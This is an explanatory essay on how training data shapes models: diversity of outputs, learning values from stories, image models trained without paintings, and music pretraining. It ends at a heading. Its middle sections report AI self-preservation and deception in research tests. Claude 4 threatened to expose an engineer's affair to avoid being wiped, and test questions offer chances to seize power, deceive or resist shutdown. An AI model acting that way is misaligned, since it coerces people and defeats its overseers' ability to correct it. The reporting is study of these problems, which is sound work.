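Few people will read hundreds of machine-written novels, so researchers often use models as judges. In *From Personas to Plot* (2026), two small models marked up and scored stories of 20 and 100 pages, and the researchers checked a sample of the judgments without knowing which system had written each story. The fiction criteria in *HoWToBench* (2026) cover much of what the 450-word excerpts couldn't show, including whether characters have inner struggles and whether the themes provoke thought. *Lost in Stories* (2026) points out that most story evaluations score overall quality and don't search systematically for contradictions, even though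 coherence gets worse as stories get longer.

All of this requires model judges to have sound taste, but they are less reliable on questions that depend more on taste. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) had 25 people rate each of 750 answers to open-ended requests. Model scores matched the average human rating less well when people disagreed about an answer or when the answers were about equally good.

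### Many models, one metaphor

Jiang and colleagues are better known for finding that models give similar answers to open-ended requests, both to their own earlier answers and to those of other models. They asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and most of the answers compared time to a river. Across 100 open-ended requests, they measured how close the answers were in meaning, on a scale where 1 means nearly identical. In 79% of cases, a single model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. The average similarity between answers from different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82.

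Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) reanalysed part of the original data in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* and found that the effect was real but smaller than it had looked. Jiang and colleagues had compared their scores with the similarity of answers to unrelated requests, which is close to 0.1. But two answers to the same request share a subject and a format even when their ideas differ, so a metaphor of time as a river and one of time as a thief can easily score 0.7. Among pairs with different ideas, between 20% and 32% scored above 0.8, compared with about 61% of all same-request pairs in the original study.

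The river metaphor held up better. It appeared in 90% of the answers that Schaeffer and colleagues reanalysed and in 80.5% of 750 answers they collected from 15 other models. These figures lack a comparison with people, who have likened time to a river since Heraclitus. If most people would also say "river", the models are reflecting them faithfully. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers online but didn't use them because they suspected that most were machine-written.

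### How averaged preferences narrow a model

A model that has read thousands of novels has met far more than one way to describe time, so something must make it choose the river so often. Post-training on human preferences is a plausible cause. Suppose a pretrained model writes happy and unhappy endings equally often, and 60% of raters prefer the happy ones. In the standard methods, a setting called β controls how firmly training holds the model to its earlier behaviour. If the training works perfectly, the result is:

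new odds = old odds × (preference odds)^(1/β)

The preference odds here are 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. With β at 1, the model would write happy endings 60% of the time, matching the raters' split. With β at 0.1, a common choice, the odds become 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58 to 1. The model would then write happy endings 98% of the time and the other kind, which 40% of raters preferred, only 2% of the time.

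Errors in the scoring make this worse. Developers usually train a reward model to score answers in place of human raters, and Jiang and colleagues found that such models can give clearly different scores to answers that people like equally. Training on those scores then amplifies a difference that people didn't express.

The evidence on whether further training makes a base model's output less varied is mixed. *Direct Diversity Optimization for Diverse Successful Trajectories in Preference Post-Training* (2026) reviews several studies in which preference training had this effect. The Norwegian models, whose most varied prose came from the one trained on fiction, also lost variety after instruction tuning. But *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (2025) reports that post-training increased the variety of meaning when only valid answers counted. Excluding invalid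 answers matters because a base model can produce a lot of rambling or broken text, which would otherwise count as variety. Preference tuning also made the vocabulary and sentence structure of creative writing more varied, though it had the opposite effect on code.

Jiang and colleagues don't settle what causes the sameness. Besides post-training, they list pretraining data, memorisation and contamination with other models' output as possible causes. Models can still produce some other metaphors. When Schaeffer and colleagues reworded their requests, for example by telling the model it was a poet who avoids clichés, the most common idea fell from 48% of the classifiable answers to about 35%. The number of different ideas didn't rise significantly, so the models mostly spread their answers more evenly over ideas they already used.

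### Rewarding uncommon answers

Developers can also change what the training rewards. Preference training usually works on pairs of answers, one to encourage and one to discourage. In *Diverse Preference Optimization*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) generate a pool of answers, then encourage the rarest of the good ones and discourage the most common of the bad ones, instead of simply pairing the best with the worst. If a glacier metaphor and a river metaphor both score well but fewer answers use the glacier, the method encourages the glacier metaphor.

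The method made stories 74.6% more diverse and the details of invented people 45.6% more diverse. Automatic judges, standing in for readers, preferred its output about as often as that of standard methods. *Creative Preference Optimization* (2025) describes a second approach, which builds variety into the training objective, and notes that both approaches increase variety with little loss of quality. It also argues that creativity requires novelty and surprise as well as variety, and proposes training for several of these qualities together.

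These methods reward a model for differing from its own usual answers, not for resembling people. A model trained this way will compare time to a river less often, even if most people would choose that comparison. To make it reflect people more faithfully, developers would have to train it toward the range of answers people give, but Schaeffer and colleagues could not get a clean sample of those answers even for something as simple as a metaphor about time.

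## Stories as a source of a model's values

Stories show people keeping promises, stealing and taking revenge, so training on them could affect how a model acts as well as how it writes. Before modern language models existed, the computer scientists Mark Riedl and Brent Harrison of the Georgia Institute of Technology proposed in *Using Stories to Teach Human Values to Artificial Agents* (2016) that a program able to understand stories could learn the unstated values of the culture that produced them. Programmers cannot list every way a robot might misbehave, but fables and novels contain many examples of misbehavior.

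### Turning stories into rewards

Georgia Tech's announcement (2016) of Riedl and Harrison's system, Quixote, gives the example of a robot that has to collect a prescription as quickly as possible. The fastest way is to rob the pharmacy. Quixote instead rewards the robot for behaving like the protagonist of stories about the same errand.

Harrison, Banerjee and Riedl, in *Learning from Stories*, describe the method in detail. Quixote groups sentences from different stories that describe the same event, then arranges the events in a tree, where each path is one acceptable way of running the errand. A learning program attempts the errand thousands of times in a simulated town and earns points whenever it takes the next step along a path:

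reward for a story event = 10 × share of the stories that include it

reward for any other step = −1

An event that occurs in 80% of the stories is worth 8 points. The tree also tracks the program's progress, because otherwise the program could go in and out of the bank forever and collect points each time.

To test the program, Quixote, the researchers wrote 213 stories themselves and matched the events to actions by hand. After 200,000 practice runs, Quixote had learned to get a prescription, withdraw money, pay for the drugs and go home. People who watched replays found it more humanlike than a program that earned points only for bringing the drugs home, by 74 comparisons to 20. Against a program modelled on human players, it won 14 comparisons, lost 42 and tied 35. When the first attempt to get a prescription failed, the human players tried again straight away, whereas Quixote went to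 the bank in between because that was more efficient.

The good behaviour also depended on the reward for buying the drugs. When the researchers deleted that reward, the program went back to stealing them, because buying takes an extra step and the program loses a point for every unrewarded step. A LessWrong post about the paper quotes Riedl as saying that Quixote had not learned the lesson "do not steal" but "simply prefers to not steal".

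In Science Friday's *Storytelling Teaches Robots Right and Wrong* (2016), Riedl hoped to go much further by giving a computer all of a society's popular fiction and having it work out that society's values. The stories in use at the time were closer to instructions, with sentences such as "John withdraws the money."

Frazier, Al Nahian and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Norms from Stories*, used *Goofus & Gallant*, an American children's comic in which Gallant always behaves well and Goofus always behaves badly, so every sentence comes with a moral label. They replaced the names with pronouns and trained BERT on half of the 1,387 sentences. On the other half, the model told good behaviour from bad 91% of the time, compared with 61% for a version that had not trained on the comic. Twenty people given the same task scored 82%. Since the model agreed with the comic's labels more often than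 people did, it probably learned the comic's particular idea of good manners, which is not quite the same as human values.

Later researchers applied the idea to text-adventure games, as in *Aligning to Social Norms and Values in Interactive Narratives* (2022) and *Story Shaping* (2023). *Story Shaping* extracts objects, places and actions from an example story and rewards a program for reproducing them. By 2024 the work had extended to large language models, as in Harrison's *Practical Value Alignment Using GPT-4o (and T5)* (2024). *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) takes it as established that agents can learn norms from stories, and describes other ways to make agents follow norms.

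### How a language model settles on a character

A language model can learn from stories without anyone converting them into points. To predict text, it has to learn how many kinds of character talk and act, including nurses, swindlers and spaceship computers. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) proposes that post-training then draws out and refines one of these characters, the Assistant. On this view, talking to an assistant is a bit like talking to a character in a story that the model is writing.

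The idea can be put as a rough formula, although a model doesn't contain an actual list of characters:

p(action) = Σ p(character given the prompt) × p(action given the character)

Suppose a prompt describes an AI that is about to be shut down. If the model gives 80% of the weight to a dutiful character that never resists and 20% to a schemer that resists 90% of the time, it will resist 18% of the time. Stories can increase the schemer's weight by making schemers seem more typical of AI, or they can change how often the schemer resists. Post-training shifts weight toward the dutiful character, but perhaps only in situations that resemble the post-training examples.

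AI characters may matter especially, because a model may well draw on them when prompted with "you are an AI assistant." Anthropic's *persona selection model* mentions HAL 9000 and the Terminator as unhelpful role models and suggests adding better ones to the training data.

### Pretraining on accounts of AI behaviour

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether training a model on text about AI changes how the model itself behaves. They compared four models with 6.9 billion parameters, each trained on about 550 billion tokens. The first was trained on ordinary web text. For the second, the researchers removed most discussion of AI, along with unfavourable mentions of fictional machines such as HAL, replacing about 9% of the documents. The other two were trained on ordinary text plus about 1% synthetic documents, which described AI systems behaving badly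 for one model and behaving well for the other.

The test had 4,174 questions, each offering one acceptable action and one that would help an AI gain power, deceive people or avoid shutdown. In one question, the AI is designing its own successor and can secretly make it loyal to itself. The researchers had generated thousands of documents for each of 2,671 of the questions, and they held back the other 1,503 to see whether the effect would spread to them. The table shows how often each model chose the bad action.

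| Training text | Questions with matching documents | Held-out questions | Matching questions, after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% | 41% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% | 31% |
| Badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% | 27% |
| Well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% | 12% |

The benefit of the documents with good examples extended to the held-out questions, and most of it remained after post-training, which used about two million sample conversations followed by preference training. Training on these documents lowered the model's scores on seven ability benchmarks by an average of 4 percentage points. Adding the documents only near the end of training worked almost as well.

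Oddly, the model in the third row, which was trained on extra accounts of bad AI, ended up better behaved than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that post-training can more easily correct a model that has a clearer idea of bad conduct. But when they added the same kind of documents only in the last tenth or the last hundredth of training, the models still chose the bad action about 47% of the time after post-training. The early exposure may therefore have been harmless mainly because so much other training followed it.

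These effects are large, but the models only had to choose between two written options, which is much easier than behaving well through a long task. The researchers also trained each model only once. Scores on standard personality tests barely changed, so the documents seem to have taught a fairly narrow lesson about AI and power. Ordinary training can also produce a low rate of bad choices without these documents. OLMo-2 and OLMo-3, two public models of similar size, chose the bad action 13% and 14% of the time under the same prompt.

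The main experiment also provides little evidence about fiction, because its synthetic documents mixed science fiction passages and film summaries with research papers, news articles and textbook chapters. In a separate comparison, Tice and colleagues tried fiction alone, and it performed much worse than the mixed documents. One collection contained 5,219 public-domain stories rewritten to include a good AI. Its version of *Huckleberry Finn*, for example, added a cheerful and steadfast AI companion. Another collection contained 28,872 new stories about a virtuous being with an invented name.

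Tice and colleagues suggest that fiction is mostly plot and scenery, and that a small model may not connect kindness on a raft with refusing to seize power. The mixed documents also had an unfair advantage because the researchers wrote them around the test questions. The rewritten stories may also have been too long. They averaged nearly 170,000 tokens, but the model could take in only about 16,000 at a time, so many of the pieces may have hardly mentioned the companion.

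### Stories about a better Claude

Anthropic got better results from fiction. In 2025 its researchers tested models in invented emergencies. In one, the model reads company emails and learns that an engineer called Kyle is about to wipe it and is having an affair. Claude 4 sometimes threatened to expose the affair. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) considers three possible explanations: post-training had accidentally rewarded this behavior, bad habits had spread from other training, or safety training hadn't covered this kind of situation and the model had fallen back on what it learned in pretraining.

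They favour the last explanation. At the time, the safety training consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats, but in the blackmail test the model worked on its own with software tools. The model may have treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and continued it the way such stories usually go. Kutasov and colleagues think the model "most likely" learned what to expect of AI characters from science fiction. In a related test about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the prompt gave the AI a name other than Claude.

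The press put the claim more strongly. Leistner (2026), in *Anthropic says 'evil AI' stories were responsible for Claude's blackmail attempts*, reported that the company thought fictional stories online had caused the behavior. According to Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act "evil"* (2026), Anthropic itself blamed "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation", which would include essays and news as well as fiction.

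No experiment has yet isolated science fiction as the cause of the bad behaviour. The test with other names shows that good behaviour was partly tied to the name Claude, but it doesn't show where the bad behaviour came from. The filtering experiment by Tice and colleagues comes closest. Removing discussion of AI lowered the rate of bad choices from 45% to 31%, but this also removed safety research and journalism along with the novels and films. Good stories could still improve a model even if bad stories had never harmed it.

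Kutasov and colleagues tested the remedy on a model that had finished pretraining. They trained it on 14 million tokens of stories about AI characters who follow Claude's constitution, the document in which Anthropic sets out how Claude should think and behave, and then on ordinary chats. The model misbehaved significantly less often than one trained without the stories, although none of the stories targeted blackmail or the other test situations.

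A later set of about 12,000 stories showed AI characters with good "mental health", for example setting boundaries or staying calm in a difficult conversation. Adding these stories to the other training documents cut bad behaviour by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. The best-known result, a fall in blackmail from 65% to 19%, came from combining stories with documents about the constitution, written as blog posts, papers and podcast transcripts. The post doesn't separate the effect of the stories from that of the documents.

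### Reasons, documents and plots

Training on explained reasoning had a large effect even without stories. Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 conversations in which the assistant turned down a chance to misbehave. Its average rate of bad behaviour over three tests fell only from 22% to 15%. When the sample answers also discussed the ethics of the choice, the rate fell to about 3%. Training on a much smaller set of conversations, in which users ask for advice about their own dilemmas, reduced it to about 1%. These percentages can't be compared directly with the fall from 65% to 19%, which concerns blackmail alone and started from a different model.

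Fiction may work partly by giving reasons, since a narrator can explain why a character decides not to make a threat. But Kutasov and colleagues don't report comparing a model trained on stories that include the characters' thoughts with one trained on the same stories without them. They are also unsure whether psychological health matters or whether any stories about kind AI characters would be enough.

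The reasons might also explain why Anthropic's stories succeeded where *Huckleberry Finn* rewritten with an AI companion failed. Anthropic's stories were about the AI's own decisions, while the companion was usually a minor character. Quantity can't explain the difference, because Tice and colleagues used about 880 million tokens of rewritten fiction, over 60 times as much as Anthropic's first set. But the base models also differed a great deal, and a larger model may be better at drawing a general lesson from a plot.

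Kutasov and colleagues then checked whether reinforcement learning would erase the improvement. They prepared four versions of a smaller Claude model, one with only ordinary fine-tuning and three that had first trained on constitution documents. All four then went through reinforcement learning that rewarded harmless behaviour. The models trained on the documents kept their lead, and the two kinds of training seemed to reinforce each other. The post describes this as a test of the documents, so it doesn't show that the effect of stories alone would last. It also doesn't show what happens when later training rewards bad behaviour. Kutasov and colleagues say their methods would not stop a model from learning to cheat if cheating were rewarded.

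### Stories written to order

Models wrote almost all of the stories in these experiments. For its first set, Anthropic gave a pretrained model the constitution and asked for stories about superintelligent AI that embodied the constitution. Tice and colleagues used six models to write their main collection. Their rewritten classics contained the most human writing and did badly, but the study didn't compare them with the originals.

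The results therefore support using stories to teach a model how to behave, but they provide very little evidence about whether a person has to write them. A developer who accepted all of Anthropic's findings could leave every human novel out of this stage of training and use more machine-written stories instead.

Researchers could test whether human authorship matters by training one model on stories about AI written by novelists and a matched model on stories an AI wrote from the same plot outlines. The novelists' stories might work better if their characters' reasons were more convincing, or worse because a good novelist would probably give the AI some faults.

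### Human conduct and human ideals

Behaving better in these tests doesn't mean behaving more like a person. Some people about to lose everything would use a secret they knew about the person responsible. Neither study put its dilemmas to human participants, so nobody knows whether a blackmail rate of 19% is above or below the human rate. Anthropic wanted the model to follow its constitution, which describes an ideal. A model can reflect what people do or what they think they ought to do, and literature contains plenty of both.

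In 2016, Riedl argued for using morally varied literature. He reasoned that learning programs pick up whatever recurs most often, and that across a whole society's fiction, antiheroes are a small minority and villains usually get what they deserve. Selecting only suitable stories risks reinforcing unintended patterns. Variety is also useful in practice, since an assistant trained on no novels about manipulative husbands may not recognise one when a user describes him.

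The experiments give this some support. The good documents that Tice and colleagues used often show an AI considering a bad action before rejecting it, so the model learns what the temptation looks like. The model that had read almost nothing about AI behaved much worse than the one with good examples, and they think it was probably ignorant of such situations.

The weak point is the assumption that the most common values in fiction are worth having. To test their classifier on *Plotto*, a 1928 handbook of stock plots for writers, Frazier and colleagues removed plots that were overtly racist or misogynistic, which cut the list from 1,462 to 900. A program that learned the most common values in the fiction of 1928 would have learned some of that racism and misogyny too. They also used only *Goofus & Gallant* strips from 1995 onward, because ideas of good behaviour had changed since the comic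 began in 1940.

This is the best reason for choosing the stories carefully, as people do with children's literature. A commenter on the LessWrong post proposed that machines, like children, should read simple moral tales first and disturbing books later. For language models, the order should perhaps be reversed. Tice and colleagues found that documents added at the end of pretraining had the largest immediate effect. Good examples cut bad choices to about 1%, while bad examples raised them to 73%. After post-training, adding the good examples late no longer had an advantage, but the harm from late bad examples remained.

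Someone has to choose the stories, however. The National Academies' *Challenges in Machine Generation of Analytic Products from Multi-Source Data* (2017) records Riedl asking who decides what an AI reads, given that different cultures would need different agents. Anthropic wrote the constitution, and its models wrote the stories. A small group can make a model consistent this way, but the model will reflect that group's ideals.

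The evidence so far suggests that a developer doesn't have to remove the darker books to benefit from good examples. Tice and colleagues also added their documents about well-behaved AI to the filtered text. After post-training, that model chose the bad action 11% of the time, compared with 12% for the model trained on everything. The difference is small enough to be due to chance. However, the filter covered only text about AI, so the result doesn't show what removing depictions of human cruelty would do.

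How a text presents bad conduct may matter more than whether the text includes it. Anthropic found that a model trained to cheat could become malicious in other ways, but not if its instructions explicitly called for cheating. Anthropic compares this to the difference between a child who learns to bully and one who learns to play a bully in a school play. A novel that makes clear that a character is a villain gives a model a similar cue, but many of the best novels don't make this clear.

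A developer could test for both kinds of fidelity by asking a model what most people would do in Kyle's case, and then putting the model in the same position. A model that had learned from both varied fiction and good role models should predict that a fair number of people would resort to blackmail, but should not do so itself.

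## Paintings and drawings in image models

Unlike a language model, an image model trains on paintings themselves, not just on text about them. Stable Diffusion 1.4, a widely used image model from 2022, learned from about 600 million captioned pictures. *Opt-In Art* (Ren, Materzyńska and colleagues, 2024) estimates that roughly a third of them contain artwork. Several groups have left paintings out of the training data to test whether a model's ability to imitate a painter such as Monet depends on training on many of that painter's works.

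### From noise to a picture

Most image models are diffusion models, which learn by removing noise from captioned pictures. The training program makes each noisy picture with a simple sum:

noisy picture = a × picture + b × noise

Over a long series of steps, a falls from 1 towards 0 and b rises from 0 towards 1, so the picture at the last step is almost pure noise. The program picks a step at random and gives the model the noisy picture from that step, the caption and the step number. The model predicts the noise, and its loss is the average squared difference between its prediction and the real noise.

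Suppose a pixel has a brightness of 0.5 and noise of −1, with a = 0.8 and b = 0.6. The model receives 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.6 × (−1) = −0.2. Other combinations of brightness and noise could also give −0.2, so the model has to use the neighbouring pixels and the caption to estimate the noise. If the caption mentions a snowfield at noon, an isolated dark spot is probably noise. To make a new picture, the program starts from pure noise and, at each step, removes a little of what the model identifies as noise.

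An adapter adds a style without retraining the whole model. The usual method, LoRA, keeps the original parameters fixed and trains only a small number of extra ones. For example, a table of 1,000 by 1,000 parameters contains a million numbers. LoRA can change the whole table by training only 2,000 numbers, which form one column and one row, and adding their product to the table.

### Earlier attempts

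Abrahamsen and Yao (2023), in *Inventing art styles with no artistic training data*, trained models only on photographs. In their first procedure, one network chooses strokes for a simulated paintbrush, and a second network is trained to reconstruct the original photograph from the painting. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and some direct likeness between the painting and the photograph. The first network has too few strokes to copy the photograph dot by dot, so it has to produce a simpler picture from which the second network can still reconstruct the subject, such as a pigeon or a dandelion. The second procedure transfers colours and textures from another photograph to the subject before painting it.

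The results look like paintings, although the training data contained no paintings. The researchers still used human knowledge of painting in the design. They built the brush and took the idea that simplicity is appealing partly from the art historian Ernst Gombrich. They don't claim to have matched an artist's sense of beauty.

*CommonCanvas* (2024) was mainly about copyright. Its developers trained image models on openly licensed pictures, using another model to write the missing captions. According to *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024), people rated the largest model about as highly as Stable Diffusion 2, even though its roughly 70 million pictures were less than 3% of the size of LAION, the web collection used for comparison. The pictures included some art, as Ren and colleagues point out, so the project didn't test whether a model needs art.

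It is hard to keep a subject out of an image model. *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning* (2026) reports that a CommonCanvas model produced recognisable pictures of Spider-Man and Mickey Mouse, although its training collection contained no copyrighted images of them. The model may have learned the characters from openly licensed snapshots of costumes and toys.

### A model trained on photographs

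Ren and colleagues filtered more strictly. They started with a large collection of photographs and dropped any whose caption contained a word such as "sketch" or "mosaic", then any that an image-matching program rated as close to such words. This left 9.11 million photographs. The share of pictures showing any art fell from 3.15% to 0.71% in samples of 10,000.

The art remaining in the sample of 10,000 was mostly sculptures, logos and installations, with no paintings. The full set of 9.11 million could still contain some. If it contained about 2,700 paintings, a sample of that size would miss all of them one time in twenty. The researchers also searched for any text input that would make the model paint like Van Gogh. They found none, which is more reassuring because the same search worked on Stable Diffusion.

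They then trained a separate adapter for each of 17 artists, using between 9 and 50 paintings per artist and about 22 on average. The training combined two losses:

- **Style loss.** The model receives a noisy painting with a caption that describes the scene and ends "in the style of sks art", where "sks" is a meaningless word. The loss is the usual error in guessing the noise, so the model learns to connect the painter's manner with that phrase.
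- **Content loss.** The model receives the same noisy painting without the phrase. The loss is the difference between its guess and the guess of the original, unadapted model. This discourages the adapter from making everything look like a painting.

The content loss had 50 times the weight of the style loss. When the researchers left it out of a test on restyling existing pictures, the style score fell from 0.29 to 0.14. (The score comes from a program that compares pictures by style, and higher is closer.)

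For new pictures, the adapted model scored 0.34 on style, compared with 0.22 for Stable Diffusion when prompted with the artist's name. It kept slightly less of the intended content, scoring 0.21 against 0.26. In a user study, people saw three works by an artist and chose which of two generated pictures matched those works better. They chose the adapted model's picture over Stable Diffusion's 76.2% of the time. The study collected 2,242 answers from 42 people, after the researchers excluded 46 others for answering too fast or failing to tell a painting from a non-artistic picture.

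Prompting with a painter's name is a weak baseline, because the adapter had trained on that painter's work. StyleAligned, which copies the style of a reference picture without further training, was a stronger one. People preferred the adapted photographic model to StyleAligned with Stable Diffusion only 31.5% of the time. The table shows style scores for five of the artists.

| Method | Model trained on photographs | Stable Diffusion 1.4 |
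|---|---|---|
| Adapter trained on about 15 paintings | 0.35 | 0.21 |
| StyleAligned, one reference painting | 0.12 | 0.43 |
| StyleID, one reference painting | 0.11 | 0.29 |

The photographic model didn't need earlier exposure to art when it could train on about fifteen paintings. In the user study, it did about as well as Stable Diffusion with the same kind of adapter. It did badly when given a single painting and no further training, so the millions of artworks in Stable Diffusion's data seem to help it pick up a style from one example. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of those artworks, because Stable Diffusion also had about 66 times as many training pictures and a different text encoder.

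### Whether art data is unnecessary

Ren and colleagues conclude that a model can produce good art without earlier exposure to art. Their model did have some exposure to writing about art, because its text encoder, BERT, was trained on text that included Wikipedia's articles on painters such as Van Gogh. This probably helped very little, since the prompts used "sks" instead of the painter's name and so had no obvious link to what BERT had learned about him. The search for a Van Gogh prompt also failed.

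Photographs are a bigger problem for the conclusion. Photographers choose the light and the framing, and many learned how from paintings, as Ren and colleagues acknowledge. They tried to trace which training pictures had most influenced the results. The top matches were all photographs for a picture in the style of Matisse, and all paintings for one in the style of Picasso. The tracing method is approximate, but the Matisse result fits the idea that ordinary scenes already contain much of what a colourful, loosely drawn style needs. The experiment therefore tests whether a model needs paintings and drawings, but provides little evidence about visual art as a whole.

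The model also still needed some paintings, about 370 in total across the 17 adapters. The researchers estimate that Stable Diffusion's data included more than 191 million artworks, so a developer who only wants to reproduce styles can apparently do without most of them.

However, reproducing a style is a fairly shallow achievement. A model could draw a supermarket in the style of *Guernica*, with every jagged outline right, without any information about what Picasso was protesting. The researchers showed the painter Alan Kenny pictures from an adapter trained, with his permission, on 11 of his works. Kenny recognised his own gradations of landscape and shape and thought his friends would too, but said that "compositionally, it is weak". Painters decide what matters in a scene through composition, so his criticism suggests that the adapter had learned the look of his paintings better than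 the thinking behind them.

### How people respond to paintings

To find out whether a model understands what a painting expresses, researchers need to know how people respond to the painting. For *ArtEmis* (2021), Achlioptas, Ovsjanikov and colleagues asked at least five people per artwork, for about 80,000 artworks, to choose the main emotion they felt and explain why. One viewer wrote that a woman of high status looked sad, like a bird in a golden cage. Viewers reported both positive and negative emotions for 61% of the artworks, and a strong majority chose the same emotion for only 46%.

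The researchers then trained small captioning models on these responses. For comparison, they inserted emotional adjectives into the captions of a model trained on neutral descriptions. The models trained on the responses came much closer to people's wording, but they expressed the majority's emotion only about 41% of the time. The comparison model did the same, though its adjectives came from a classifier also trained on the responses. Giving the models trained on the responses a predicted emotion as well raised their figure to 52%. People judged half of one such model's captions to be at least as human as a real viewer's. Achlioptas and colleagues suggest this may be because the captions were more commonplace.

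Later collections added more viewers. *ArtELingo* (2022) collected 790,000 responses in Arabic and Chinese and found that the added diversity improved captioning models. *No Culture Left Behind* (Mohamed, Li and colleagues, 2024) covered 25 more languages for 2,000 artworks. One picture produced disgust in a Burmese speaker and awe in a Malay speaker. With only about nine annotators per language, some of the apparent differences between cultures may be differences between individuals.

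### Training on viewers' responses

*ArtECulture* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 16 multimodal models could predict the majority emotion among English, Chinese or Arabic speakers viewing an artwork. The best model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, was right 49.9% of the time. By comparison, a typical viewer agreed with the majority in their own language group about 72% of the time. Larger models weren't reliably better. InternVL3.5, with 8 billion parameters, scored 47.0%, while GPT-5.5 scored 44.1%.

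Fine-tuning on the responses raised the score of Qwen3.6-27B, an open model from Alibaba, from 44.8% to 68.5%, close to the agreement of an individual viewer. The model also improved from 28.7% to 42.5% on a separate test with other kinds of images and questions, so it hadn't just memorised quirks of the first collection.

Part of the gain may still come from learning which emotions people tend to pick. In another experiment, Chen and colleagues gave the model notes on what particular objects mean in a culture, without changing its parameters. Relevant notes raised its accuracy for Chinese viewers from 38.7% to 63.9%, but randomly chosen notes raised it to 55.1%. Most of the improvement evidently didn't depend on information about the objects in the picture.

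The fine-tuned model predicted people's feelings more faithfully, but it got worse at explaining its answers. Native speakers preferred the original model's explanations in 59% to 76% of comparisons, depending on the language, and the fine-tuned model's in 13% to 26%. Across the open models, fine-tuning halved the average length of an explanation to 15 words. Chen and colleagues think this happened because each picture came with several different explanations, and a short, vague sentence was the safest match for all of them. Training on the full spread of feelings, or on critics' longer explanations, might avoid the problem.

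### Reading a painting as a critic would

In *Artwork Interpretation with Vision Language Models*, Padó and Thomas (2025) asked three small open models eight questions about each of 38 artworks. Thomas is an art historian, and the two researchers judged the answers themselves. The models usually described the scene correctly and often named a plausible emotion, but they were poor at interpreting symbols, allegories and myths. Delacroix's *Medea* shows a mother with a dagger who is about to kill her children. One model described "a tender and intimate moment between a woman and a child", which fits the usual meaning of a mother with children but misses the dagger that reverses it.

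More knowledge of art didn't always help. The largest of the three models mistook Seurat's *Circus Sideshow* for his better-known painting of people on a riverbank and described a mixture of the two. Padó and Thomas suspect that the models had trained on some writing about art, because they were surprisingly good at describing technique. The developers haven't published enough about their data to confirm this.

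Stronger models do better at interpretation. *Cross-Cultural Expert-Level Art Critique Evaluation with Vision-Language Models* (Yu, Wen and colleagues, 2026) compared critiques by 15 models with expert critiques of 294 works from six traditions. Gemini 2.5 Pro came first with 4.27 out of 5. Most models scored higher on Western art than on Chinese art, and the researchers conclude that models describe better than they interpret. But Gemini scored 4.38 for depth of interpretation and only 3.56 for factual accuracy, so accuracy seems to have been its bigger weakness.

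All these scores came from one judge, Claude Opus 4.5, which the researchers adjusted slightly to fit human ratings. The ranking is rough, because GPT-5's scores disagreed strongly with Claude's in a trial and human experts agreed only moderately with one another about interpretation. In a preliminary test, adding one to three expert critiques to the prompt made the models' own critiques worse, perhaps because the models copied the experts' style.

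Scores also depend on the form of the question. *EduArt* (2026) uses art history questions from educational exams. Some models that exceed 94% on multiple choice fall below 25% when they have to complete a text in their own words, or below 10% when they have to find errors in one. Multiple-choice scores could therefore greatly overstate models' ability in art history.

A model can also write a critique that judges like but that differs in substance from what people write. *Can MLLMs Critique Like Humans?* (Ghiasvand, Amirizaniani and colleagues, 2026) compared nine models with people who had commented on 1,227 photographs in an online forum. In the main test, all four model judges preferred the strongest models' critiques to the human ones. But when the judges and two people rated how similar the models' critiques were in substance to the human ones, every model scored between 1.81 and 2.59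 out of 5, close to "mostly different". The models commented on nearly every aspect of a photograph, while people picked out a few. Choosing what to mention is a large part of criticism, since it shows what the critic cares about.

### The missing experiment

No published ablation seems to isolate what paintings contribute to a model's general reasoning. Ren and colleagues tested drawing, and Chen and colleagues trained on people's responses to art rather than on the art alone. The filter that removed art from 9.11 million photographs could make such an ablation fairly easy. Researchers could train one multimodal model on a collection that includes paintings and another on the same number of pictures, with the paintings replaced by photographs. They could then test both on motives, metaphors and jokes as well as on pictures. A third model, trained on the photographs plus what viewers and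 critics have written about the paintings, would show whether that writing can provide the same benefit as the paintings.

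## Music as training for language models

Themes return in music much as names and topics return in prose, even though the two share no vocabulary. A few researchers have therefore trained networks on music first and then on language, to see whether the music makes the language easier to learn.

### From a piano performance to tokens

The usual source is MAESTRO, a collection of classical piano performances stored as lists of notes, with the key the pianist pressed, when, for how long and how hard. Nomura (2026), in *Listen and Chant Before You Read*, turns each note into four tokens. They give its position in the bar (on a grid of 16), its pitch (one of 128), its length (one to eight sixteenth notes) and its loudness (one of four levels). Another token marks the start of each bar. A bar that opens with a loud middle C and continues with a softer E one beat later becomes:

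bar, position 0, pitch 60, length 4, loud, position 4, pitch 64, length 4, soft

The vocabulary has 160 entries, including three special tokens. The model learns by predicting the next token, as it would with text. The order of the token types is fixed, so the model quickly learns that a pitch follows a position, but predicting which pitch is much harder.

The grid discards a lot of what distinguishes one pianist from another. A note played a twentieth of a second late usually falls in the same slot as one played on time. Experiments with these tokens are therefore better evidence about composition than about performance.

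When the model moves on to English, its vocabulary grows from 160 tokens to 50,257. The embeddings, which represent each token as a list of numbers, depend on the vocabulary, and so does the output layer, which assigns each token a probability. No English word corresponds to "pitch 60", so Nomura fills both with random numbers. The layers in between can carry over, including the attention layers, which let the model draw on earlier tokens, and the feedforward layers, which process each position separately.

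In Nomura's smallest model, the layers kept from music training contain about 25,000 parameters, while the new English embeddings contain about 804,000. Immediately after the switch, the model predicts English no better than chance, so any benefit from music has to appear in how fast it learns the language.

### Music before Spanish

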